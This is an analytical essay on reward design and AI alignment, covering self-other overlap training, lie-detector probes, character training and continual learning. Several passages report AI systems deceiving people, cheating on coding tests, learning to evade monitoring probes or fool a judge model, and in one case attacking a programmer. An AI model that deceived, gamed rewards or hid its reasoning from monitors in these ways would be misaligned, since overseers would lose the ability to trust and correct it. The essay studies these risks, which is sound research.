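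If Byrnes is right about that, Pope's comparison is weakest on the point that matters most for compassion. Pope's practical advice also runs into trouble with the AI that lies about its experiments, because developers can avoid rewarding a lie only if they notice it. But his more modest claim, that reward strengthens whatever the system was doing when the reward came, holds for both kinds of system, and Anthropic's coding experiments are a good example.

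A third view separates understanding feelings from sharing them. To predict text about people, a language model has to learn what they believe and feel. Sharing those feelings doesn't improve its predictions, so training on prediction doesn't teach it to. A reader of an essay on Byrnes's ideas concluded that the sharing is the part of human empathy worth studying. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes what people might have beyond understanding. It suggests that people are kind because they simulate someone else, predict what that person would want, and have an added component that makes them value that outcome for its own sake. A language model may already be able to do the simulation, in which case engineers would need to supply only the added component.

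This argument fits an agent better than a pretrained model, which can continue the words of a kind person without any added component. The problem becomes serious when reward training pushes the model towards results, because understanding people well then helps it flatter or deceive them.

### Making a model represent itself and others alike

Self-other overlap training is the most direct attempt to build part of human empathy into language models. Some neuroscientists think empathy depends on similar brain activity for one's own experiences and other people's. Studies have found more of this overlap in extreme altruists and less in people with psychopathic traits. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to create the same overlap artificially.

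They gave a model pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one, the model wanted to steal an object and had to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a man called Bob wanted to steal the object and the model had to suggest a room to Bob. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity at one layer for each prompt, and adjusted the weights to reduce

loss = average of (A_self − A_other)²

where A_self and A_other are the two sets of activity. The loss contains no score for the model's answers, so nothing in the training directly rewards honesty. Training three models five times each took about 65 minutes on one graphics processor.

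To test the result, they put the model in a house with "burglar Bob", who asks which room contains an expensive object that both of them want to steal. Sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The table shows how often each model deceived him and its score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability marked out of 10.

| Model | Deception before | When asked to be honest | After overlap training | MT-Bench before and after |
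|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 7.26, 7.30 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81, 8.40 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96, 8.50 |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect, while the training worked well, though the two larger models lost a little ability. The effect of the training also carried over to reworded versions of the puzzle. In a treasure-hunt story, the two larger models stopped deceiving Bob completely, but the smallest still did so 99.7% of the time. In an escape-room story, the smallest model's deception rate fell only from 98.8% to 59.2%.

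The models could still tell Bob from themselves. When Bob and the model had seen the same object in different places, the two smaller models always gave the location Bob had seen, and the largest did so 95% of the time. Carauleanu and colleagues also report less deception in small reinforcement learning agents that move around a simulated space, so they don't regard the method as specific to language models.

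The method copies the similarity between two representations from human empathy, but not a reward or anything that would make another person's distress unpleasant. The result also has a less encouraging explanation. A model asked where it should go to steal something will name the room that contains it. If training makes the model treat Bob's question like its own, it will give Bob the same answer, which happens to be true. This would reduce lying in such puzzles without the model having any concern for Bob. One critic of the general idea pointed out that if a person wants coffee, the AI should bring it to them, not get one for itself.

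In a discussion with the speaker of an earlier talk on the idea, Byrnes raised another problem: he thinks an agent that keeps learning would unlearn the overlap. Suppose eating a cookie has a value of 10 for the agent and, because of the overlap, seeing Joe about to eat one has a value of 2. When Joe eats the cookie, the agent gets no reward, so it learns to distinguish Joe's cookies from its own. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of Joe's cookie drops from 2 to 1 after the first cookie and to about 0.002 after ten.

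The speaker suggested that other incentives might preserve the overlap, and then agreed that the brain probably has some special protection against unlearning it. Byrnes wants researchers to find out what that protection is. His own proposal is the predictor that learns only when people are present.

A language model with fixed weights wouldn't lose the effects of overlap training while people used it, but further reward training on tasks where deception increases the reward could undo them. Developers could do the overlap training last, or repeat it. Carauleanu and colleagues tested their models soon after the training, so their results don't show how long the honesty would last.

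Byrnes also doubts that lasting overlap would be safe by itself. An AI that suffered whenever it saw people suffer might painlessly kill everyone, or turn its attention to cartoon characters who were always happy.

### Goals where more is not always better

Hunger doesn't make people eat without limit, because food is much less rewarding once they have eaten. Biologists call this kind of regulation around a target homeostasis. An AI whose goals could be satisfied in this way would have less reason to gather resources endlessly.

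*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could pursue such goals. The tests were simple text games of 100 steps, and each model played each game ten times. At every step the model saw the full history and a separate score for each objective.

In one game, the model has to keep a quantity near a target by choosing how much to consume. Random changes lower the quantity by an average of one unit per step. Each unit consumed earns one point, but if the quantity is more than 10 units from the target, the model loses ten points for every unit of the distance. Consuming about one unit per step works well. A model that consumed five units per step would be about 40 units over the target after ten steps, and would then lose about 400 points per step while gaining only five.

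In another game, the model harvests a resource that grows back. It can take five units per step indefinitely from a full stock of 20. If it takes everything, only one unit grows back each time.

The models often played sensibly for tens of steps. They mostly managed a single quantity, but with two they tended to drift into raising one without limit and ignoring the other, even as the penalties grew. In the harvesting game, one model took too little and oscillated pointlessly, while the other took so much that it slowed the regrowth. The failures began long before the history filled the models' context windows. Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the failures resemble the behaviour of a runaway optimiser and are too systematic to be simple confusion.

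These games imitate a homeostatic drive but not its role in learning, because the scores were only text in the prompt and never changed the models' weights. A person's hunger trains their desires over many years. It is also unclear whether the models wanted more of anything. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the escalation might be self-imitation, in which a model that has been raising a number continues the pattern in its earlier outputs. That would be a failure of prediction, which a homeostatic reward during training might not fix.

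Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so the failure rates may be out of date. The experiment still gives developers a reason to check long runs before trusting a limit they have set only in a prompt.

### Rewarding what a model thinks

Neither overlap training nor the homeostatic games gives a language model anything like Byrnes's sympathy reward. To create one, engineers would have to read the model's own estimate of how somebody feels and make the training reward depend on it. The closest experiments on language models use detectors for lies.

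The main objection to all such rewards is that they rely on an imperfect monitor of the model's thoughts, so the model may learn to hide the monitored state instead of changing its conduct. A common detector is a probe, a simple formula that scores a model's internal activity for, say, deception. Once training penalises high scores, a low score no longer shows that the model is honest, and developers can't rely on the probe to check. Yudkowsky made this argument in 2022, and Mowshowitz calls training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". A sympathy reward could fail in the same way if the model learned to represent its users as contented while treating them no better.

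*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the objection that rewarding a language model based on its thoughts would teach it to hide bad ones, unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect them all. But Byrnes thinks the brain also uses rewards based on thoughts and partly avoids this problem, because its rewards train desires and not beliefs. Someone who hates the thought of a friend in pain can't get rid of that feeling by gradually changing the belief that the friend is in pain, because prediction keeps the belief accurate.

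The escape is only partial, because Byrnes added a case he had overlooked shortly after publishing the essay. If an agent already has two deceptive plans available and happens to try the one that doesn't set off the detector, the reward will make it try that plan more often. Byrnes thinks something similar happens in some autistic adults, who find innate reactions to eye contact overwhelming and learned early in life to direct their attention so as to avoid them. They can still understand that someone is angry, but the understanding no longer sets off the reaction. He thinks the brain's method is worth studying but accepts that it may not be viable for AI.

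One reader suggested building the same separation into language models with gradient routing, a technique that confines a training signal to chosen parts of a network. The reward from a probe would then change only the parameters responsible for desires. The reader admitted that nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters, or how to create them without making it less capable.

Others think the objection is too sweeping. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and that only experiments can show whether internal states are a worse stand-in than behaviour. Training tends to find the easiest way to improve the score, so a detector doesn't have to be unbeatable, as long as evading it is harder than learning to behave well. The essay describes a greater risk from probes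 that developers keep retraining during training, because this pushes the model towards internal states that no probe can read.

Critics replied that developers need at least one detector that they never use in training. The critics also expected AI companies to adopt any method that seemed to work and leave others to prove that it caused concealment.

Some researchers want to go much further and train on a model's internal states. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* calls this the most promising path, because current methods only define what a good output looks like. Goodfire, an interpretability company, makes a related case for steering a model during training instead of relying on tests to catch problems afterwards.

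The experiments so far support both sides. *Avoiding AI Deception*, from the research group FAR.AI, found that training with a lie detector made models honest if the detector caught most lies and deceptive if it caught few. Models also became more deceptive under GRPO than under a method that uses a fixed set of answers, because GRPO lets them explore their own answers, which gives them more chances to find a lie that works.

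In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on models with up to 405 billion parameters. A probe checks each answer during the labelling stage of RLHF. Suspicious answers go to an expensive, reliable reviewer, and the others go to a cheap one that can be fooled. Training is otherwise ordinary RLHF, with a KL penalty as a further guard against hidden lies. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% in the largest. A cheaper version that rejects every suspicious answer did almost as well.

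The detectors were much less useful on data unlike their training data. When set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained and tested on the same kind of data wrongly flagged 0.3% of a Llama model's honest answers and 1.9% of a Qwen model's. Detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged up to 14% and 67%, respectively. Anthropic likewise describes earlier studies in which lie detectors that worked on one type of lie failed on another.

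The method of Hollinsworth and colleagues is also only partly like a human drive, because the probe reads the model's thoughts only while reviewers are labelling the answers. The final reward comes from a reward model that reads text, so in Byrnes's terms it is still behaviourist. This probably makes concealment less likely, but the reward model can't distinguish an honest answer from a lie if the two look the same in the text. In their dataset, the lie was always visible from the conversation.

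So a language model only partly meets the condition about thoughts. Researchers can detect some lies in material similar to the detector's training data. A sympathy reward would need a detector for how the model represents other people's feelings, and that detector would have to keep working across millions of unfamiliar conversations while training pushed the model to evade it.

### Training a character instead

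Character training is a simpler way to make a language model kind than giving it innate drives. Developers train the model to predict examples of an assistant that fits a written description, such as Claude's constitution, and then reward the answers that people or another model judge to fit it best. This teaches the character directly, so developers don't have to work out which drives would produce it.

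Giving a language model human values works because a pretrained model has already learned what good people are like. Pope argues that how easily a model can be given a tendency depends roughly on how much data shows it. Yudkowsky once set the problem of getting an AI to copy a strawberry down to its cells and do nothing else. No human has ever lived for that goal, so a model has no examples to learn it from, whereas it has countless examples of people acting on ordinary human values.

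Training on a small amount of text can change a model's preferences. *Bioalignment* (2026) measured how far models prefer synthetic solutions to biological ones in areas such as energy and manufacturing. Further training on as little as half a million tokens moved two 3-billion-parameter models towards the biological ones without reducing their abilities. The training used examples rather than an innate drive. The change was modest, though, and a preference among technical solutions is much simpler than concern for other people.

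Models can also learn more from examples than developers intend. After OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance and asked it for ten ways to get money quickly, the model's first suggestion was to rob a bank. If a few bad examples can bring out a bad character, good examples may be able to bring out a good one, and character training relies on this. But a flaw in the examples can also affect behavior well beyond the trained task, as cheating on coding tests did in Anthropic's experiments.

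As long as imitation still strongly shapes a language model's behaviour, character training makes most of Byrnes's drive design unnecessary. A brain-like agent would need a drive that makes the thought of vaporising the aliens feel bad, but a language model can learn from text that decent people refuse to do such things, and refuse too. Engineers who tried to write a sympathy reward for a language model would face the unsolved problem of reading feelings reliably, and might gain little that good examples couldn't provide.

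Character training is weak when a model does long, difficult work under heavy reward training. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real programmer in this setting despite its character training. Byrnes's analysis of why rewarding results teaches concealment is already useful to language model developers facing this problem, although he has no finished reward function to offer them.

Character training has no such value for the AI he mainly worries about, because an agent without social drives would learn from the examples only how a kind assistant behaves.

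## Whether a model that keeps learning would stay humanlike

Character training works on language models because they first learn to imitate people. In February 2026, Byrnes argued that no superintelligence could be mainly an imitator, so its kindness would have to come from something other than imitation.

### The dilemma

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) is a conversation with an imaginary optimist, who points out that neither people nor chatbots are usually ruthless. Byrnes's answer rests on four premises.

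1. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences must have some way of finding the rare actions that work, because random actions practically never would. Only two ways work in practice. One is imitating skilled people. The other is consequentialism, which means searching for actions that bring about a wanted future.
2. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people have already recorded.
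3. A superintelligence would have to go far beyond it, as humanity did between the Stone Age and today without anyone supplying the training data.
4. Consequentialism is ruthless by default, because a search for whatever achieves a goal will include harmful methods unless something rules them out. An AI that wants someone to be happy might drug them.

So either language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation and some other kind of AI reaches superintelligence, or developers change language models until they rely on consequentialism. Byrnes expects the first but thinks it hardly matters which happens, because he expects a ruthless superintelligence in both cases unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

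If he is right, reward design matters for language models as well as brain-like AGI, so even someone who is sure that nobody will ever build a brain-like AGI has a reason to study reward design. But the same reward function might not work for both, because a consequentialist language model might still lack a separate value function.

The argument also depends on the premise that a language model changed in this way would lose the kindness it had learned from text. Byrnes spells out this premise only in his replies to readers. Humans are consequentialists too, but most aren't ruthless. He attributes this to their social instincts, so "by default" means without social instincts or something with the same effect.

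### Imitating someone who is learning

In March 2026, Byrnes defended the second premise with the narrower claim that imitation can't teach a model how to keep learning. By continual learning he means lasting, open-ended learning in which new knowledge builds on old. His examples are AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, and a person who spends 20 years in a new career. Both work out things that nobody has shown them.

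Suppose a program learns the Atari game Breakout, changing its weights over a million steps as it goes from random play to expert play. Engineers train a second network, built like a language model, to predict the learner's next move throughout this process. They then freeze the second network's weights and let it play. Byrnes expects it to reproduce the kind of play it was trained on, but not to keep improving for another ten million moves, as the learner could.

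The frozen network would have to mimic the learner's long series of weight changes, each building on the ones before, using only its temporary internal activity. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could find the learner's algorithm by searching through every possible program, but a real network is limited to what its layers can compute. Byrnes argues that, in practice, the only way to find out where millions of steps of a learning algorithm lead is to run them. If the AI runs them, its progress comes from that algorithm rather than from imitation.

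He applies the same reasoning to people. A model that had read the diaries of 1,000 people spending a month on category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, would learn the subject and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of a field that nobody has invented yet.

Byrnes accepts that a frozen model can imitate a few steps of learning, so the dispute is over how many steps it can imitate. One reader objected that ten years ago his argument would have seemed to rule out models doing eight-hour programming jobs, which require getting to know unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take roughly a century of reading day and night, could do those jobs without learning anything new. His reply may be true, but it makes his claim hard to test, because he can attribute almost any success to recombining old knowledge.

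Two experiments with small systems give some evidence that training can produce a learning algorithm inside a network. In *Automating Continual Learning*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) trained self-modifying networks to develop their own learning algorithms, rewarding them for doing well on new tasks without forgetting old ones. They report that this largely overcame the forgetting. One of Byrnes's readers also trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard method for choosing between slot machines, and the network kept learning for twice as long as its training runs had lasted. Neither experiment was anywhere near the scale of inventing a science.

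Other researchers have trained models on recordings of reinforcement learning agents as they improve. Byrnes looked through several of these papers for a model that had discovered better strategies than any in its recordings, and found none. He compares these models to someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat the boss in a video game and then does it in two. That person has learned how to beat the boss, which is different from learning how to learn. He suggests an easy test, which is to end the recordings while the agent is still improving and see if the model keeps improving.

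### A model that has never seen linear algebra

A frozen model can still write down what it has learned and read it back later. Byrnes's first thought experiment is meant to show why such notes aren't enough. Developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training data and then train a model from scratch. They then put several linear algebra textbooks into its context window, the text the model can see at once. He predicts that the model couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the books, or develop the subject further.

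A model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed sequence of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A student learns these over weeks, and her brain changes as she goes, so matrices are familiar by the time she gets to eigenvectors. The model's weights don't change, so for every token it has to go from knowing no linear algebra to understanding the relevant chapter in a single pass through the layers.

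Another researcher replied that models can get round this limit by writing out their reasoning. Once the later layers have worked out what a matrix is, the model can write an explanation, and the early layers can start from that explanation on later passes. A 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens could in principle use a million layers in sequence. But each token carries little information between passes, at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. The model also keeps its internal activity from earlier tokens, but only layers deeper than those that produced the activity can use it.

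Byrnes sees the model's notes as equivalent to a textbook. If no textbook could explain eigenvectors to a newcomer in one pass, the notes couldn't either. A student who sent her notebook back in time to herself before the course would still need weeks of study. The other researcher thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try a different explanation when the first didn't help. This process could be messy and inefficient, as the human invention of linear algebra was.

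Nobody disputes that a single pass is limited. It is still unknown how much a well-chosen explanation can reduce the work left for the next pass, and Byrnes's argument doesn't settle this. He said that nobody had run his experiment. Models trained only on old text, such as Talkie, would allow a rough version. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes using them to study values. Researchers would describe a philosophical breakthrough from after the training period in the model's prompt, see if it worked out the consequences, and then try training it on the breakthrough instead. The same comparison with a later branch of mathematics would test Byrnes's prediction.

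### The sealed box

Byrnes's second thought experiment is about where a learning model's goals come from. Someone seals millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position would develop new sciences and schools of philosophy, and Byrnes asks what the models would need in order to do the same.

A reader suggested to Byrnes that competent adults who forgot everything after an hour might still invent things by taking obsessive notes. He imagined a relay of such people trying to invent linear algebra, each working for an hour before the next took over. He thought they would fail, however many there were and however long their notes, because none of them would have time to absorb the concepts well enough to add to them.

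The models would therefore have to keep updating their weights, and something would have to choose which new ideas to train on. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up. For example, if 2% of accepted results are wrong and each new result depends on 50 earlier ones, only about 36% of new results would have entirely sound foundations. Byrnes concludes that the box needs some ground truth for deciding which ideas to keep. He argues that this amounts to an objective, and that centuries of training on it would make the models better at achieving it by any means available.

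Meanwhile, human text would become a shrinking share of the models' training data. If each year in the box added as much data as the original pretraining, human text would be half of the total after one year and 1% after 99 years.

Some researchers expect a simpler solution. One long shared Byrnes's view that learning within the context window isn't enough, but found that this view made his predictions worse. He now leans towards betting that a model can keep learning if developers occasionally fine-tune it on its own reasoning. Byrnes doubts that a closed group of models could get useful new concepts into their weights this way. When a reader pointed to a new AI system for mathematics, Byrnes replied that it relied on a proof checker for ground truth, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one.

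AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so language models can produce results nobody had found before. This weakens the view that they are stuck near human data, but not Byrnes's claim that they need some ground truth to get further. But the ground truth doesn't have to be dangerous. A model rewarded only for valid proofs has few chances to gain reward by deceiving people, while one rewarded for growing a company has many. How ruthless the models in the box became would therefore depend partly on what they were trying to learn.

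### What models could retain by late 2026

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the fixed weights of current models to amnesia, because a model loses everything it learned in a conversation when the conversation ends. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called this a "huge huge problem", and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed.

The usual remedy is to have the model save notes and reusable instructions. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested this on 120 professional tasks, each a series of five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer's assistant must list the fixes in a newer version of a chip design and later use that list to diagnose a bug. The models' weights stayed frozen, but notes carried over between tasks. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments and finished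 all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure.

It is hard to tell from these scores whether the models can learn on the job, because the scoring was so strict. A submission had to satisfy every item on a checklist, which averaged about 27 items, and one failure ended the whole series. A system that learned nothing but had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would complete 46% of the assignments and finish 24% of the tasks, almost the same as the actual result.

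In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tried to separate learning from existing ability by measuring how much systems gained from experience. Agents often drew too much from what they had just seen or failed to reuse what they knew. Simply leaving past experience in the context window worked better than systems designed to manage memory. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents in a simulated bank whose rules they have to look up. Leading models solved about 25% of the tasks in published tests, and only about 40% when the crucial documents were already in the prompt. Having the right text in the prompt therefore isn't enough, but Byrnes's explanation may not be the right one here, since banking rules aren't a new science.

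Other researchers have found faster ways to move text into the weights. An established method, context distillation, trains a copy of the model that can't see a document to answer as the original does with the document in view. Training reduces

KL(p(y | x, c) ‖ p_c(y | x))

where c is the document, x a question, y an answer, p the original model and p_c the copy. This is slow, because it requires a new training run for every document. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, instead trained a second network to predict the weight changes directly. It reads a document once and, in less than a second, produces an adapter, which is a compact set of changes to add to the model's weights. For a block of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, the basic adapter would need 80,000 numbers instead of 25 million. On a standard reading test, a 2-billion-parameter model with the adapter scored 82.5%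 as well as it did with the passage in view.

When a reader suggested this method as a counterexample, Byrnes said it wasn't what he meant by continual learning. He has a point, because the copy learns to match what the original already does with the document in view. If the original misunderstands a linear algebra textbook, the adapter will store the same misunderstanding. Repeating the process chapter by chapter might help, because a model with the first chapter in its weights might understand the second well enough to store that too. If this worked, it would answer the objection about layers, but a test of recall from single passages can't show that it would.

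*Internalizer* (2026) applied a similar method to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. With a document stored in an adapter, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This shows that the method can work on a large model, but next-token accuracy measures recall of wording, and *Internalizer* leaves the adapters' accuracy on real tasks for later work.

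*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports the experiment closest to Byrnes's box. A 27-billion-parameter model examined its own graded answers to maths problems and edited its weights directly. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, describes how the model found a pattern of internal activity that separated its finished answers from those that ran out of tokens, and weakened that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. The model corrected a bad habit and invented no new mathematics, but it improved itself without a human engineer choosing the edit. It also needed grades to identify what to fix, as Byrnes would expect.

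In a comparison of eight ways to teach models new material, online reinforcement learning was best at replacing outdated facts, though it was sensitive to errors in the reward. Prompt-based methods adapted quickly but did worse on later tasks, and distillation was stable but slow to replace outdated facts. If developers choose methods by how well they work, reward may well become part of how deployed models learn.

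### Whether kindness would survive the learning

One of Byrnes's readers suggested that imitation could produce safe consequentialism, since people pursue goals, learn from the results and mostly remain decent. A model that imitated a conscientious scientist might do research as that scientist would and refuse to hurt people to get a result. The reader wondered whether training on long records of human work could capture the effects of social instincts so well that Byrnes's research would be unnecessary.

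Byrnes answered that imitation captures how people behave at a given time, but not the process by which they learn and change. In his account of the brain, learning mostly doesn't rewrite the circuits behind a person's social drives. Years in a cut-throat profession may change someone's habits, but the drives keep making kindness and approval rewarding. This suggests a further difference from language models, whose kindness is stored in the same weights that further training changes, with nothing separate from those weights to restore it.

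Another reader pointed out that people often learn from being surprised, which is neither imitation nor a dangerous pursuit of goals. Someone who finds a shop closed on a Monday learns something without wanting anything new. Byrnes agreed, but said his two categories describe how an AI chooses what to do. An AI can't decide which experiment to run, or which idea to think about next, just by making better predictions.

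His answer narrows the first premise and makes the dilution argument less alarming. Much of what the models learned in the box could be facts about their world, and learning those wouldn't reward them for being ruthless. We therefore can't infer much from the shrinking share of human text about how quickly their character would change. But researchers have found that fine-tuning a model even on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken its safety training. Jack Morris turned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b back into something like a base model by training it on a small collection of web text.

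The most practical proposal is to continue character training for as long as the model learns. One researcher thought this, combined with the initial character training, was more than 50% likely to keep AGI based on language models nice. If developers reserved a tenth of each year's training for character, its share would stay at a tenth however long the model kept learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a hypothetical version in which the model gets a little character training each day before going back to work.

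Byrnes called this an interesting idea but expects it to stop working. Character training relies on patterns in human text, such as the fact that people who say they will be honest usually are. If everyone in that text who promised honesty then lied, training a model on the same promise would make it lie. The further a model's weights drift from what it learned in pretraining, the less reason there is to expect the words of its constitution to produce the intended behaviour.

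Developers could instead have a fixed copy of the original model judge the new one's behaviour. Byrnes thinks strong training would teach the new model to fool the judge, while weak training would eventually fail to correct it. Training of intermediate strength may work, particularly if the judge can improve too. A reader of *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggested letting the agent and its overseer learn together, so that the agent couldn't keep exploiting the same biases.

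Character training of this kind is a form of reward design that would keep rewarding good conduct while everything else changes, roughly as social drives do for a person. Byrnes and his critics disagree about whether a judge that learned its standards from human text could provide that reward, or whether it would take something closer to the short rule he is looking for. A judge that was given only the model's outputs would also be behaviourist in his sense, so it could teach the model concealment.

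A model could also stop being humanlike without becoming ruthless. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes agents that reflect on conflicts between their values and resolve them by adopting a simpler principle, as some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. This could lead an agent to care about animals, or to justify mass murder to end suffering. The agent would keep its conclusions after a chat ends and might pass them to other copies through shared memory. Byrnes's dilemma doesn't cover this possibility, and a reward for kindness wouldn't necessarily prevent it, since the agent might reinterpret what kindness requires.

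Ordinary work could change a model's values too. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. Developers can remove such incentives from training environments before release, but have much less control over what customers ask a model to do. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) makes the related point that methods such as RLHF assume a single model that stays the same after training.

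### If memory comes first

These risks would be smaller if AI agents learned on the job mainly by keeping notes. Suppose a model can see a million tokens at once, needs half of that space for its current task, and writes 1,000 tokens of lasting notes per task. At ten tasks a day, it could work for 50 days before the space ran out. The developers might then release a better model, which could take over the notes and shorten them. Note-taking wouldn't produce new sciences in Byrnes's box, but most jobs don't require that.

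*angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends keeping as much of an agent's memory as possible in plain text, where people can read, edit and delete it. For learning in the weights, it suggests switching back to the original model whenever the new one's outputs differ too much from the original's, as measured by the KL divergence used in post-training. This limit would protect the model's character but might also prevent it from learning anything truly new. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that companies may keep agents without such limits in-house to work on the hardest problems, such as cancer research. If so, the first systems to resemble Byrnes's box would be inside AI companies.

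Seth Herd, a researcher who worked for years in a laboratory that models the cortex, shares much of Byrnes's view of the brain but expects AGI based on language models to arrive before brain-like AGI. He is also a co-author of the series that includes both essays. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, introduces that series. In an earlier exchange with Byrnes, Herd agreed that language models alone were approaching a plateau, but thought that developers could reach AGI by combining them with memory systems and software that organises their work. Language models' progress in 2026 has made the plateau harder to believe.

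Herd hopes that such agents will learn badly before they learn well, because people might take the danger more seriously after watching an AI slowly improve itself. He thinks that general agents could be hard to align even if today's language models are fairly easy to align. If he is right about the order, the first AGI might keep most of its new knowledge in notes and most of its character in weights learned from human text. Byrnes's drives would add little to such a system at first. They would matter more once its developers let it rewrite those weights in pursuit of an objective.

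## Whether a brain-like learning algorithm could be found and built

Byrnes's reward design suits brain-like AGI best, which nobody yet knows how to build. He expects somebody to work it out, because the human brain already runs the right kind of algorithm, which *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks language models lack this algorithm and rely instead on huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

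### The argument from the cortex

The human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks these units start out random and all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design has to fit in the genome. It has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people with this design went from living on the savannah to building computers and rockets.

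He concludes that there is a fairly compact learning algorithm that can scale to AGI, and that computer scientists haven't found it. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the six layers do. If one of them were complete, programmers could turn it into a simulation that learned to see, talk and start companies, but the existing simulations are only toy models.

Byrnes also expects AGI to need much less preparation for each new job than most people who work on language models expect. He expects them to suggest teaching an AI to run a restaurant by collecting emails and files from successful owners, or by building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. No human owner needed either. Eight billion people share basically one brain design, and those who want to run a restaurant can work out how.

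The claim that the cortex is uniform has some support. Asterisk calls it a popular idea in neuroscience and cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes would expect this if evolution put most of its detailed design into the drives and left the cortex generic. But counting cell types can't show that different areas of cortex run the same algorithm, and many evolutionary psychologists think the cortex contains specialised modules.

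The human genome has 3 billion base pairs carrying two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, and only some of that concerns the brain. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, so even the whole genome would provide only one bit for every 17,000 synapses. The design must therefore be far simpler than the finished brain, but it could still be complicated. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that the genome has room for 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover.

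Human history is good evidence that one brain design can do many things, but weaker evidence that researchers will find that design soon. Turning an ape's brain into a human one may have taken only small changes, but *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay critical of Byrnes, points out that the drives behind it took hundreds of millions of years of selection. Another reader suggested that rat brains might already contain all the fundamental insights. Evolution would then have spent the time since on problems such as supplying a bigger brain with blood, whereas a researcher could scale up by changing one number and buying more graphics cards.

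### One graphics card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes estimated how much computing power it would take to run a human-level AGI once it had been trained and its developers had spent a few years making it efficient. His upper limit comes from the brain:

10¹⁴ synapses × 1 spike per second × 1 operation per spike = 10¹⁴ operations per second

Byrnes started from a report by Joe Carlsmith that allowed for ten times as many spikes through synapses and up to 100 operations for each, but he thinks those figures are too cautious. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second, which is close to Byrnes's limit. He also thinks the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes.

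He would lower the estimate further, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a program could run the brain's algorithm without simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. He does not justify the specific factor of 100.

Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level AGI at human speed. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median of 108 forecasts on a similar question was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 3,000 times his upper limit. A reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that graphics cards reach their top speed only when multiplying dense tables of numbers. The brain's activity is sparse, with few synapses carrying a signal at any moment, so they might run a brain-like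 algorithm much more slowly.

By 2025, Byrnes was guessing that one gaming card would be enough to train the AGI as well, with a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². A card doing 10¹⁴ operations per second would need more than six years, but Byrnes thinks it might take many months. These are rough guesses, and he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

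### The comparison with AlphaZero

Byrnes thinks that once a brain-like system does anything that impresses people, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. He expects the system to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in at most two years, and perhaps within a single training run. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, the same progress takes people and AIs millions of person-years of research.

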